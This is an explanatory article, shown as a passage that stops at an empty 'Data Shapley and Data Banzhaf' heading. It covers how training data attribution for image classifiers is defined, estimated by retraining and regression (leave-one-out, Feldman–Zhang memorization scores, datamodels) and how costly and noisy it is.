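# Training data attribution for image classifiers: what it measures, how it is computed and what it costs

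## What does it mean for a training example to shape a prediction?

Training data attribution (TDA), also called data attribution or influence analysis, estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a trained model. For an image classifier, the output concerns one test image, called the query, and the training examples are the labelled images the classifier learned from. The central question is how the prediction would change if a particular training image had not been there. Koh and Liang (2017) asked this counterfactual question about neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and most later work has kept their formulation.

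Training data attribution (TDA) explains a model's prediction by identifying the training images that influenced it. More familiar explanation methods take the trained model as given and mark the pixels of the query image that mattered most to the prediction.

### How training turns images into parameters

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. The usual loss for a single image is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is zero when p = 1 and grows without bound as p approaches zero.

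The search proceeds by small steps. At each training step the program takes a batch of images and computes the gradient of their loss, that is, the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

Here θ denotes the parameters, g the gradient and η the step size, or learning rate. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, using batches of 512 and 24 passes through the data. On the full training set, that is about 2,300 steps, and each image is used in 24 of them, each time in a batch with 511 others. Every later step starts from parameters changed by the earlier ones, so no separate part of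 the finished model belongs to any one image. Measuring an image's contribution therefore requires a comparison with models trained differently.

Training also involves chance, because the starting parameters, the order of the images, and the small crops and flips that many recipes apply to them are random. A number called the seed fixes all of these. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, which may disagree considerably on a given query.

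### The output to explain

Attribution explains a single number, called the model output. This could be whether the classifier is right, the probability p it assigns to the correct class, or the loss. The usual choice is the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99.

Part of the reason is that the simpler outputs can reach a limit and stop changing. Ilyas, Park and colleagues found that over 30% of the CIFAR-10 test images were either always right or always wrong across all the models they had trained. Correctness never varies for these images, so there is nothing to attribute, even if removing some training images would make the models much less sure. They also trained 200 models on one fixed subset of the data and checked, for each test image, whether the outputs followed a normal distribution, which suits the least-squares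 fitting they planned to use. Correctness, probability and loss failed the check for almost every image, while the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit) passed. The check is only a heuristic, as Ilyas and colleagues say. The log-odds are similar to this margin, but subtract a smooth version of the maximum over all the other logits.

The other reason is that, if f denotes the log-odds, the loss −ln p equals ln(1 + e^(−f)) for any number of classes. As Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK*, this is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had accurate attribution formulas.

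The loss and the log-odds determine each other, so for a single deterministic model, choosing between them doesn't affect how the training examples rank. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, computed exact effects for a logistic regression on small images of clothing. A soft margin that is a strictly monotonic function of the loss ranked the training examples just as the loss did, while the plain logit and the hard margin gave markedly different rankings. When effects are averaged over seeds, however, even the loss and the soft margin can give different rankings, because averaging the values of a nonlinear function generally gives a different result from applying the function to the average.

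### Scores and what they measure

An attribution score is the number that a TDA method assigns to one training example for one query. The same photograph of a truck may help with one query and hurt with another, so a full set of scores for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, has 500 million entries. When the output is the log-odds of the correct class, a positive score means that including the example in training raises the log-odds, and a negative score means that including it lowers them. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. The magnitude of the score gives the strength of the effect. The sign flips when the output is the loss, and flips again when a paper reports the effect of removing an example rather than including it, so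 readers have to check the convention before comparing published scores.

"Presence" still needs a definition, and at least four quantities compete for it.

The most direct is the effect of removal. Write f(S) for the output after training on the set S. The leave-one-out effect of example i is

f(S) − f(S without i)

where the second term requires a new training run. This is the quantity that most people have in mind when they ask what an image did.

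The same definition applies to removing a group of images, such as all the training pictures of one particular car, if i stands for the whole group instead of a single image. The effect of removing the group can't always be worked out from the leave-one-out effects of its members. For example, if the training set contains a picture twice, removing both copies may change the prediction a lot even if removing either one alone changes nothing.

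Infinitesimal reweighting avoids the jump from present to absent. Each example gets a weight w that multiplies its loss during training, with w = 1 for presence and w = 0 for absence, and the method measures how fast the output changes as w moves away from 1. Koh and Liang average the loss over n examples, so removal corresponds to a weight change of −1/n, and they estimate its effect by multiplying the initial slope by that change. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the weight. An image that the model fits easily might have a slope near zero at w = 1 but a steep slope near w = 0. In the clothing experiment, Li and colleagues compared exact removal with exact reweighting of various sizes, and the rankings diverged as the size of the reweighting changed.

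The last quantity averages the effect of adding an example over random training sets. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) draw random subsets of the other examples, each holding 70% of the data, train with and without example i added to each subset, and average the difference in the probability of a correct answer. If the duplicated picture raises the log-odds by 1 when its twin is absent and by 0 when its twin is present, its leave-one-out effect is 0. The twin is missing from about three in ten random 70% subsets, so the averaged effect is about 0.3, and both values are correct. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls measures of this kind weighted marginal contributions. They include the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

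Two methods can therefore disagree without either being inaccurate. This is the main point Li and colleagues make, and they add that methods can also disagree because they differ in what happens to the model after the data change. The exact effect of one additional gradient step on an example was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of reweighting the example slightly and training until the model converges again. A low correlation between two methods is evidence of error only if both estimate the same quantity, and even then it doesn't show which one is wrong.

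### Additivity

Attribution methods score training examples one at a time, but many uses involve groups of examples. Additive methods score a group by summing its members' scores. If three images have scores of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, an additive method predicts that removing all three will lower the log-odds by 0.4. Park and colleagues apply the same rule to whole training sets, predicting the output for any subset by summing the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score, the standard test of TDA methods, compares how these predictions rank different subsets with how the outputs of models retrained on those subsets rank them.

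Some methods, including the Shapley value, use additivity as an axiom. Methods based on infinitesimal reweighting imply it, because a first-order approximation in the weights is a sum with one term per example. In both cases, additivity is an assumption about how training behaves. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples can have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

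### The average model and the model at hand

So far f(S) has stood for the result of training on S as though there were only one. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of an actual run as

f(S, seed) = F(S) + ε(S, seed)

where F(S) is the average over all seeds and ε is the remainder, which averages to zero. Most attribution methods aim at changes in F. They concern the training recipe, or in the words of Ilyas, Park and colleagues "model classes, not specific models". The remainder lies outside their reach by construction, since a difference between two runs on identical data cannot have its cause in the data.

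That remainder is large. For a small network on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that the variance due to seeds was 3.43 times the variance of F across random training subsets at the median query. On such a query, someone who knew F perfectly would account for only about 23% of the variance in single-run outputs (1 divided by 4.43).

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines a different task, single-model attribution. This task fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the output depends only on the weights of the training examples. The goal is to predict how this particular run would have ended on different data, so ε is part of the prediction target rather than noise. The task is harder in the sense that perfect single-model predictions, averaged over many seeds, give perfect predictions of F, but perfect knowledge of F is not enough to predict any one run.

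Whether to measure an example's effect on one trained model or its effect across training runs depends on the purpose. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from starting parameters and batches often obscures the influence of a single example. They advise trusting attributions only for the rare pairs of training and test examples where the influence persists despite this noise. That is sound advice for anyone who wants to learn about the data set or predict the next training run. It is less compelling for someone who must account for a classifier already in use, because the effect on that one model is what matters, even if another seed would have erased it.

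Removing a training example can also change how much predictions vary between training runs, even when its average effect is near zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a data point in a small regression problem whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs.

### Ten models with, ten models without

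Suppose we measure a training image's effect on a query directly, by training ten models with the image and ten without it, each from a different random seed. The log-odds on the query average 2.1 with the image and 1.6 without it. That difference of 0.5 is about equal to the standard deviation among models that differ only in their seeds.

The estimated leave-one-out effect is 0.5, which near these averages corresponds to a fall in the correct-class probability from about 89% to 83%. The standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/10), or about 0.22, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.95. If the experimenter picked the image in advance, they can reasonably conclude that it helps on average, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it helps a little or a lot.

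The conclusion is weaker if the image was chosen because it ranked first in a search. Among 50,000 images with no effect, more than a thousand would show a gap this large in one direction or the other by chance. The averages also don't establish the image's effect on an individual model. If the outputs are normally distributed and the true effect is 0.5, a randomly chosen model trained with the image will have lower log-odds than a randomly chosen model trained without it about one time in four. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if similar images were also removed, or if the training set were half the size.

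Pairing each model trained without the image with one trained on everything from the same seed cancels part of the seed noise in the difference. With a correlation of 0.8 between partners, the standard error in the example would drop from 0.22 to 0.10. *LoRIF* (2026) used this design on a small language model, with the same starting parameters and data order within each pair. Fifty removals at 50 seeds each still took 2,550 runs. Small effects are the main difficulty, because detecting an effect of 0.05 as reliably as one of 0.5 takes a hundred times as many runs. Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring every example's leave-one-out influence directly takes about n/σ² runs, for n examples and a standard deviation of σ. With 50,000 images and σ below 0.1 in the probability of a correct answer, that means training millions of models.

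## What does retraining on random subsets show about single examples?

Measuring every leave-one-out effect exactly takes n + 1 trainings, one on all n examples and one more for each example left out. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that anyone who keeps the models can then analyse a new query by running each model on it once, with no further training. Training the models takes far longer. In 2020 Feldman and Zhang needed about four hours on one graphics processor to train a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. At that speed, leaving out each image once would occupy one processor for about 23 years. Their models for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, took about 50 hours each on eight processors. Leaving out each ImageNet image once would occupy those eight processors for more than 7,000 years. Both figures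 assume only one seed per removed image, and averaging over 20 seeds would multiply them by 20.

### Why a single image rarely makes a visible difference

Part of the reason is that most training images, like the picture stored twice, have others that can take their place. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) illustrates this with eight training points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. Removing any whole cluster makes the classifier fail on the test points near it, but only the lone point has a leave-one-out effect. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so removing a typical one leaves 4,999 others.

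Random variation between training runs hides much of the remaining effect of a single example. Nguyen and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained it with and without each image, from ten random starting points, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. For each of 250,000 pairs of training and test images, they tested whether the effect of removing the training image differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.69, far above the customary threshold of 0.05. Each image made up 0.2% of that training set, a hundred times its share of the full CIFAR-10 training set.

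With the starting parameters fixed and only the batches varied, the average p-value fell to 0.49. That improvement may not hold for longer training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), fixing the data order and the random crops and flips reduced the variance in test accuracy by 26% when training lasted 4 passes through the data. With 32 passes or more, varying any one source of randomness produced about as much variance as varying all of them.

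### One set of models for every pair

Feldman and Zhang's solution was to leave out many images at once, at random, and to sort the models afterwards. They draw t random subsets of the training set, each with 70% of the images, and train one model on each subset. For every model they record which images it trained on and which training and test images it classifies correctly. To find the influence of training image i on query q, they split the models into those that trained on i and those that did not, and subtract one group's accuracy on q from the other's:

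infl(i, q) = P(q correct | i in the subset) − P(q correct | i not in the subset)

Here P is a share of models. The memorization score of a training image is its influence on itself:

mem(i) = P(i correct | i in the subset) − P(i correct | i not in the subset)

With 4,000 models, about 2,800 will have trained on a given image and 1,200 will not. If 90% of the 2,800 and 70% of the 1,200 classify the query correctly, the influence is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. To measure the influence of a different training image, the same 4,000 models are regrouped by whether they trained on that image, again about 2,800 to 1,200. For a different query, the groups stay the same and only the record of which models classified it correctly changes. One set of models therefore covers every pair of training image and query, whereas leave-one-out retraining needs a separate model for each training image.

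The comparison works because the other training images are present or absent at random in both groups. Their effects cancel on average, leaving only noise, so the difference estimates the leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets. However, all the subsets have the same size, so a model trained on i has one fewer of the other images than a model trained without it. On CIFAR-100 that is one image in 35,000, which Feldman and Zhang treat as negligible.

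Averaging gives a duplicated image a score that falls quickly towards zero as the number of copies grows, though less abruptly than in exact leave-one-out retraining. If a query depends on having at least one of k interchangeable images in the training set, each image receives 0.3^(k−1) of the full effect, which is 9% for three images and about 0.2% for six.

The average over random halves of the data approximates the Banzhaf value, a different rule for dividing credit from the Shapley value. Feldman and Zhang remark that such subsets would give nearly the Shapley value, but this doesn't hold in general. Under the formulas that Brajovic and colleagues derive for their clusters, each point in a cluster of ten gets 1/512 of the cluster's worth by the Banzhaf rule and 1/10 by the Shapley rule, which gives small subsets much more weight.

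A memorization score near 1 means that models classify the image correctly only if they trained on it, so its label can't be predicted from the rest of the data. Large networks fit almost all of their training images, so the score is usually close to the error rate on that image among models trained without it.

### How many models it takes

Each score is a difference between two proportions. If a is the accuracy on the query with the training image and b the accuracy without it, the standard error is approximately

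√( a(1−a)/(0.7t) + b(1−b)/(0.3t) )

In the example with 4,000 models and an influence of 0.2, this comes to 0.014. The table gives the standard error when the accuracy is about the same in both groups.

| Models trained | Query correct in 50% of models | Query correct in 95% of models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 4,000 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
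| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many models. When half the models classify a query correctly, it takes about 48,000 models for an effect of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

Feldman and Zhang also prove an upper bound on the mean squared error, where p is the smaller of the included and excluded fractions:

1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

For 2,000 models and p = 0.3, the square root of the bound is 0.049, twice the largest error in the table for that number of models. The bound does not depend on the size of the training set, so 2,000 models give the same guarantee for 1.28 million images as for 50,000, although the effects may well be smaller in the larger set.

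For a fixed number of training runs, it is better to give every model a new subset than to repeat subsets with new seeds. At the level of seed noise Vary and colleagues measured for their median CIFAR-10 query, training ten models with different seeds on each subset would roughly triple the variance of an influence estimate compared with training every model on a different subset. They also point out that each run supplies the outputs for all queries, so its noise is correlated across them. A training image may therefore appear to help five similar queries because of chance variation in the same runs.

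### What the 2020 study found

Feldman and Zhang built the estimator to test Feldman's earlier theory that natural image collections contain many rare kinds of picture, and that a classifier can do well on rare test images only by memorizing the few training images that resemble them. They trained 4,000 models each on CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 2,000 on ImageNet, using ResNet-50s for the photographs and a simplified Inception network for the digits. With all the training data, their training procedures reached about 76% test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 73% on ImageNet. More accurate procedures existed at the time, but they took too much computation to run thousands of times.

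About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabeled examples.

Removing the memorized 32% of ImageNet's training images and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 points for removing equally many images at random. About a third of the randomly removed images would also be memorized, so the comparison understates the difference between memorized images and the rest. The effect per image is still tiny, since removing some 410,000 memorized images led to about 1,700 fewer correct answers on 50,000 test images.

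The theory also predicts that particular memorized images help the model classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images with the same label in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Data set | Pairs found | Distinct test images | Test images with only one such training image |
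|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

The influence threshold had to be high because the search covers so many pairs. ImageNet has about 64 million pairs with matching labels, roughly 20 million of which include a memorized training image. If every query were as noisy as a coin flip, chance alone would push the estimates for more than 400 of these pairs above 0.1, but almost none above 0.15. Feldman and Zhang set the threshold by repeating the search on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 models. The searches found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list also appeared on the other. Agreement dropped clearly at thresholds around 0.1. Estimates for pairs just above the threshold will still be somewhat inflated, since pairs are more likely to pass it when their influence is overestimated.

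A further experiment on CIFAR-100 provides stronger evidence than the pair counts. Retraining 100 times without any of the training images in the 1,015 pairs lowered accuracy on the full test set from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The scores therefore correctly predicted which test images would be affected. This confirms the largest influences as a group, but doesn't test the millions of smaller scores.

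The pairs of training and test images with the largest influence scores, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which the collectors had let into both sets. More than 80% of the pairs scored below 0.4, and most of those were similar-looking pictures that did not come from the same series.

To save time, Feldman and Zhang also trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. Training was 720 times faster, but only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the 457 high-influence pairs found this way had no visible similarity. They conclude that most memorization happens in the earlier layers. Retraining only the last layer without an image therefore doesn't fully remove that image's influence, because the earlier layers were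 trained on it.

### How the scores have held up

Feldman and Zhang published their estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and researchers still use them as a reference. A data set on Hugging Face includes them alongside other measures of example difficulty. The models are public too. The ImageNet checkpoints take up 367 GB and come with records of which images each model was trained on and which it classified correctly, according to *Heldout Influence Estimation*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's documentation.

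The ImageNet scores have had less scrutiny than this use might suggest. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) compares them with the curvature of the loss around each image and reports a cosine similarity of 0.72. This is weak support, because cosine similarity does not subtract the averages, so even two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The paper also found that 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature in one training setup belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. The memorization score of such an image depends heavily on how often its duplicate is in the training subset.

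Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, ran the check that the 2020 study lacked. For each of 150 random CIFAR-100 images, they retrained without that image and compared the memorization they measured with an estimate from 250 models trained on random halves of the data. The Pearson correlation was 0.76 and the rank correlation 0.71. Since they used only one run per removed image, seed noise in the retraining measurements must have lowered both figures, and the underlying agreement is probably better. The check covers only an image's effect on the model's prediction for that same image, which is usually far larger than its effect on the prediction for a test image.

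Kozal and colleagues also show that how strongly an image is memorized depends on the other training data and the network. Scores for the same ten classes of CIFAR-100 rose as they added other classes to the training set, and fell in deeper networks, although those networks overfitted. Feldman and Zhang had found that scores on CIFAR-100 agreed well across four architectures, with differences that tracked the architectures' accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists the scores' sensitivity to architecture and training method as an open problem. The scores released in 2020 come from ResNet-50s of moderate accuracy, so anyone who applies them to a current classifier is assuming that its scores would be similar.

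A more basic objection is that "memorization" is the wrong name for the 2020 score. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recomputes the CIFAR-100 scores with a different network and compares them with how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to the images. The two measures were uncorrelated, and the paper argues that the 2020 score directly measures generalization. This argument has some merit, because the score depends almost entirely on how well models classify an image they did not train on. Whatever the score is called, the estimates still measure how much an image's presence in the training set affects its own classification.

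A low memorization score is no evidence that a model has retained little about an example, because near-duplicates can lower the score. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 models on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the influence of every image on every other. In the clearest case, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it, so what the models learned from the two can't be attributed to either image alone. It is hard to see whether a classifier retains such an example despite its reduced score, because a classifier only outputs a class. In a language model, Meeus and colleagues found that texts with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique texts, yet the model reproduced them far more closely.

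Computing requirements still limit how well others can use the estimator. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), which tests whether manipulating images can inflate their scores, trained only 100 models per scoring run for lack of computing power. With 100 models, the standard error of one image's score can reach 0.1, even if half the models were trained on that image. Averages over many images are still usable, but rankings of individual images are much less so. Like the other recent retraining experiments, this one used small images. The 32% figure for ImageNet still comes from the 2020 models.

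### The ImageNet score matrix

A full table of influence scores for ImageNet has a row for each of the 1.28 million training images and a column for each of the 50,000 test images. It has 64 billion entries and takes up about 250 GB at four bytes each. With 2,000 models, almost all the entries are indistinguishable from zero. The 1,641 pairs that passed the thresholds are about one entry in 39 million.

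Every entry in the matrix comes from the same 2,000 models, so the matrix contains far less information than its size suggests. One table of yes-or-no values records which models trained on which images, and another records which models classified which test images correctly. Together they take about 330 MB, and multiplying a rescaled version of the first by the second reproduces the matrix. A new query adds one column, which requires checking whether each of the 2,000 models classifies it correctly but no new training. Datamodels start from the same kind of record but fit a regression to it instead of comparing two averages.

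## Can a classifier's output be predicted from the list of its training images?

A datamodel is a formula that predicts a classifier's output on one query from the list of images the classifier trained on. It uses neither the pixels of those images nor any further training. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced datamodels, write the list as a vector z with one entry for each image in the full training set: 1 if the image is in the subset and 0 if it is not. They trained a network on each of many random subsets and recorded its output on every query. For each query they then fitted a weighted sum:

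predicted output = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

### Fitting the weights

The regression chooses the weights that minimize

(1/m) Σ (f(S) − predicted output for S)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where the first sum runs over the m trained models and f(S) is the margin on the query after training on subset S. The second term, called an L1 penalty, charges each weight in proportion to its size. A weight stays at zero unless its image improves the prediction by enough to pay for it, which suits the expectation that a query depends on few training images. The penalty also stops the regression from fitting seed noise. Without it, 300,000 models gave worse predictions for new subsets than 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each query by trying 100 values and testing the results on 50,000 models that they had set aside.

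The weight wᵢ is an attribution score because it is the amount by which the predicted output rises when image i joins the subset. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that if each image enters the subset independently with probability p, then with unlimited models and no penalty, wᵢ equals the average effect of adding image i to a random subset of the others. The L1 penalty moves all these averages towards zero by the same amount, and the smallest become exactly zero.

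When each model is trained on a random half of the data, the unpenalized weights therefore converge to the same differences of averages that Feldman and Zhang's estimator computes. In practice, the two methods differ in the penalty, the choice of output and the number of models. Ilyas and colleagues changed these one at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the scores ranked the outputs of new models for each query.

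| Method | Models | Output | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Right or wrong | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Right or wrong | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| Regression with L1 penalty | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

The largest gain came from replacing right-or-wrong answers with margins.

### Four million models

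The study covered CIFAR-10 and FMoW, a set of satellite images in 62 classes of land use. FMoW had 21,404 training images and 3,138 test images. The study trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 18-layer ones on FMoW. The table gives the number of models and their test accuracy for each subset size.

| Share of training images | CIFAR-10 models | Accuracy | FMoW models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
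| 10% | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | |
| 20% | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

When trained on all the images, the networks reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 33.8% on FMoW. The number of models varies with subset size because small subsets rarely contain a given image and large ones rarely lack it. For each CIFAR-10 image, about 150,000 models at every subset size fall into the smaller group, whether that is the models trained with the image or those trained without it.

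Training each CIFAR-10 model on half the data took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so training all 300,000 models would have taken a single processor about 59 days. When the query is itself a training image, the regression excludes every model trained on it. TRAK produces similar scores with much less computation.

### How accurate the predictions are

The main result from Ilyas and colleagues is a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and actual margins on new random halves of CIFAR-10. They calculated each actual margin by averaging over 100 models trained on the same subset, which removes most of the seed noise. They also pooled all the queries, which makes the high correlation weaker evidence that the predictions capture the effect of the training subset. If average margins differed between queries with a standard deviation of 4, and the choice of subset moved the margin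 on any one query by about 0.5, a formula that used only each query's average, with no information about the training subset, would reach a correlation of 0.99.

The rank correlation of 0.32 in the first table avoids this problem because it compares subsets within each query. It appears to be computed from single training runs, so seed noise limits how high it can be. If that noise was as large as Vary and colleagues measured on their median CIFAR-10 query, even perfect predictions of the average output would give a correlation of only about 0.48.

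The removal experiments are stronger evidence. For 300 CIFAR-10 and 100 FMoW test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of training images from the full set, retrained 20 times without each group, and compared the change in margin with the sum of the group's weights. Using the change removes each test image's own average margin from the comparison. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, across groups of 10 to 1,280 images chosen in several ways. Pooling groups of different sizes still raises these correlations, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. But the regression was fitted only to random subsets of a fixed size, so it could have failed to predict targeted removals from the full training set.

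Further checks mostly supported the weights. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had a negligible effect. Predictions became less accurate for removals of up to 10,240 images and when an 18-layer network replaced the one that had supplied the data.

### How few removals flip a prediction

Removing a random half of CIFAR-10 lowers test accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, but individual predictions can depend on very few images. Ilyas and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the average margin on a query negative, so that models typically get it wrong. They could not try every set, so they used a linear datamodel, in which the best candidates for a set of any given size are the images with the largest weights. They removed the top 10, 20, 40, and up to 1,280 images, retrained 20 times at each size, and interpolated to find where the average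 margin crossed zero.

Removing 250 or fewer training images, at most 0.5% of the training set, was enough for about half of the 300 queries. (The number is below 200 in the paper's introduction.) For a fifth of the queries, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Other methods of choosing images included gradient-based scores and similarity between the network's internal features, and the best of them needed more than 600 removals for the same fifth.

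These numbers are upper bounds, because a smaller set that can't be found from the weights might also work. They include a 20% safety margin, which raised the share of queries for which retraining confirmed the flip from 67% to 92%.

Changing the labels of training images affects predictions more than removing the images. Giving 35 chosen images the label of the strongest wrong class flipped the prediction for half of the queries. Training on mislabeled images pushes the classifier toward the wrong class, so this result does not show that the original prediction depended on those 35 images.

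### Subset size and the images that surface

The ranking of training images depends on the share of the data in each subset. If a query needs at least one of six interchangeable images, adding one of them matters only when the other five are absent. Each image therefore receives 59% of the full effect when subsets contain 10% of the data, 3% when they contain 50% and 0.1% when they contain 75%. In one of the study's examples, datamodels from 10% subsets found a set of near-duplicates of the query that datamodels from 50% subsets missed.

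Small subsets have the opposite weakness. If the output for a query depends on two particular images together, adding one helps only when the other is present, which happens in about 10% of the small subsets and 75% of the large ones. Ilyas and colleagues add that the output for an unusual query may depend on a handful of images that small subsets almost always lack, so the regression attributes the effect to a larger group. They tested the general pattern on a simulated linear regression with a million subsets and found that small subsets best predicted the effect of removing common groups of examples, while large subsets were best for rare groups.

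### Duplicates and subpopulations

The training images with the largest weights usually resemble the test image, so datamodels are useful for finding test images that have leaked into the training set. Nine crowd workers compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its top-weighted training images. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers said a training image showed the same scene.

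Crowd workers can only judge by appearance, but FMoW records where each picture was taken. About 20% of its test images lie within a quarter of a mile of a training image, although the dataset's makers had already removed duplicates. Searching by datamodel weight turned up more of these nearby pairs than searching by similarity between a network's internal features.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the weights of different queries, which are similar when the queries depend on the same training images. Grouping queries with similar weights split CIFAR-10 classes into subpopulations of images that look alike. To check that such patterns reflect how the networks learn, they found the main directions along which the weights vary and removed the training images most important to one end of a direction. Margins fell for the test images at that end and rose for those at the other end, while the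 average margin over the whole test set barely changed.

### Why a straight line can fit a neural network

A datamodel only has to describe how a network's output varies with the training subset, even though that output is a highly nonlinear function of the input pixels and the network's parameters. Saunshi and colleagues write the dependence on the subset as the sum of a constant, a term for each training image, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole training set, with the terms chosen to be uncorrelated across random subsets. The best linear formula then keeps the constant and the single-image terms, and its mean squared error equals the variance from the terms for pairs and larger groups.

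Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two identical images is in the training set and 0 otherwise. If each image is included independently half the time, the best linear formula is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, where each z is 1 if that image is included and 0 if not. The formula predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero, one and two copies, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1. It still accounts for two-thirds of the variance. It correctly predicts that removing both copies lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing only one lowers it by 0.5.

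Random sampling makes the linear formula more accurate in large data sets. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 2,500 of the 5,000 truck pictures, give or take a few dozen, and most smooth curves are nearly straight over such a narrow range. This does not explain why the formula also predicts the effect of removing whole groups, and Ilyas and colleagues say that why it works is an open question.

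Saunshi and colleagues offer a partial answer based on stability. If two training sets that overlap only slightly more than chance give similar outputs, interactions can contribute only a little to the output's average square. About 44% of 1,000 test images scored above 0.9 out of 1 on their stability measure. But the measure includes the constant term, so a query with an average margin of 5 and a variance of 1 across subsets scores at least 0.96 even if all of that variance comes from interactions. High stability therefore means that the prediction error is small compared with the margin, but the weights may still not explain why the margin changes.

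The estimated fit was worst for queries near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero. In a small example in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), with a two-layer network and training points near the boundary, a curved formula had a much lower error than a linear one. On CIFAR-10, *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted datamodels with interaction terms and found both redundant groups of similar images and images from different classes that had a joint effect. The accuracy gained from such terms probably varies a good deal. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) cut the prediction error by 89% on a reasoning task they had designed to contain strong interactions, but when they trained a language model on factual associations, the share of variance explained rose only from 0.58 to 0.67.

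The regression also averages over seeds, so we can't use its weights to explain why one run misclassified a query that most runs on the same data classified correctly.

### Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf

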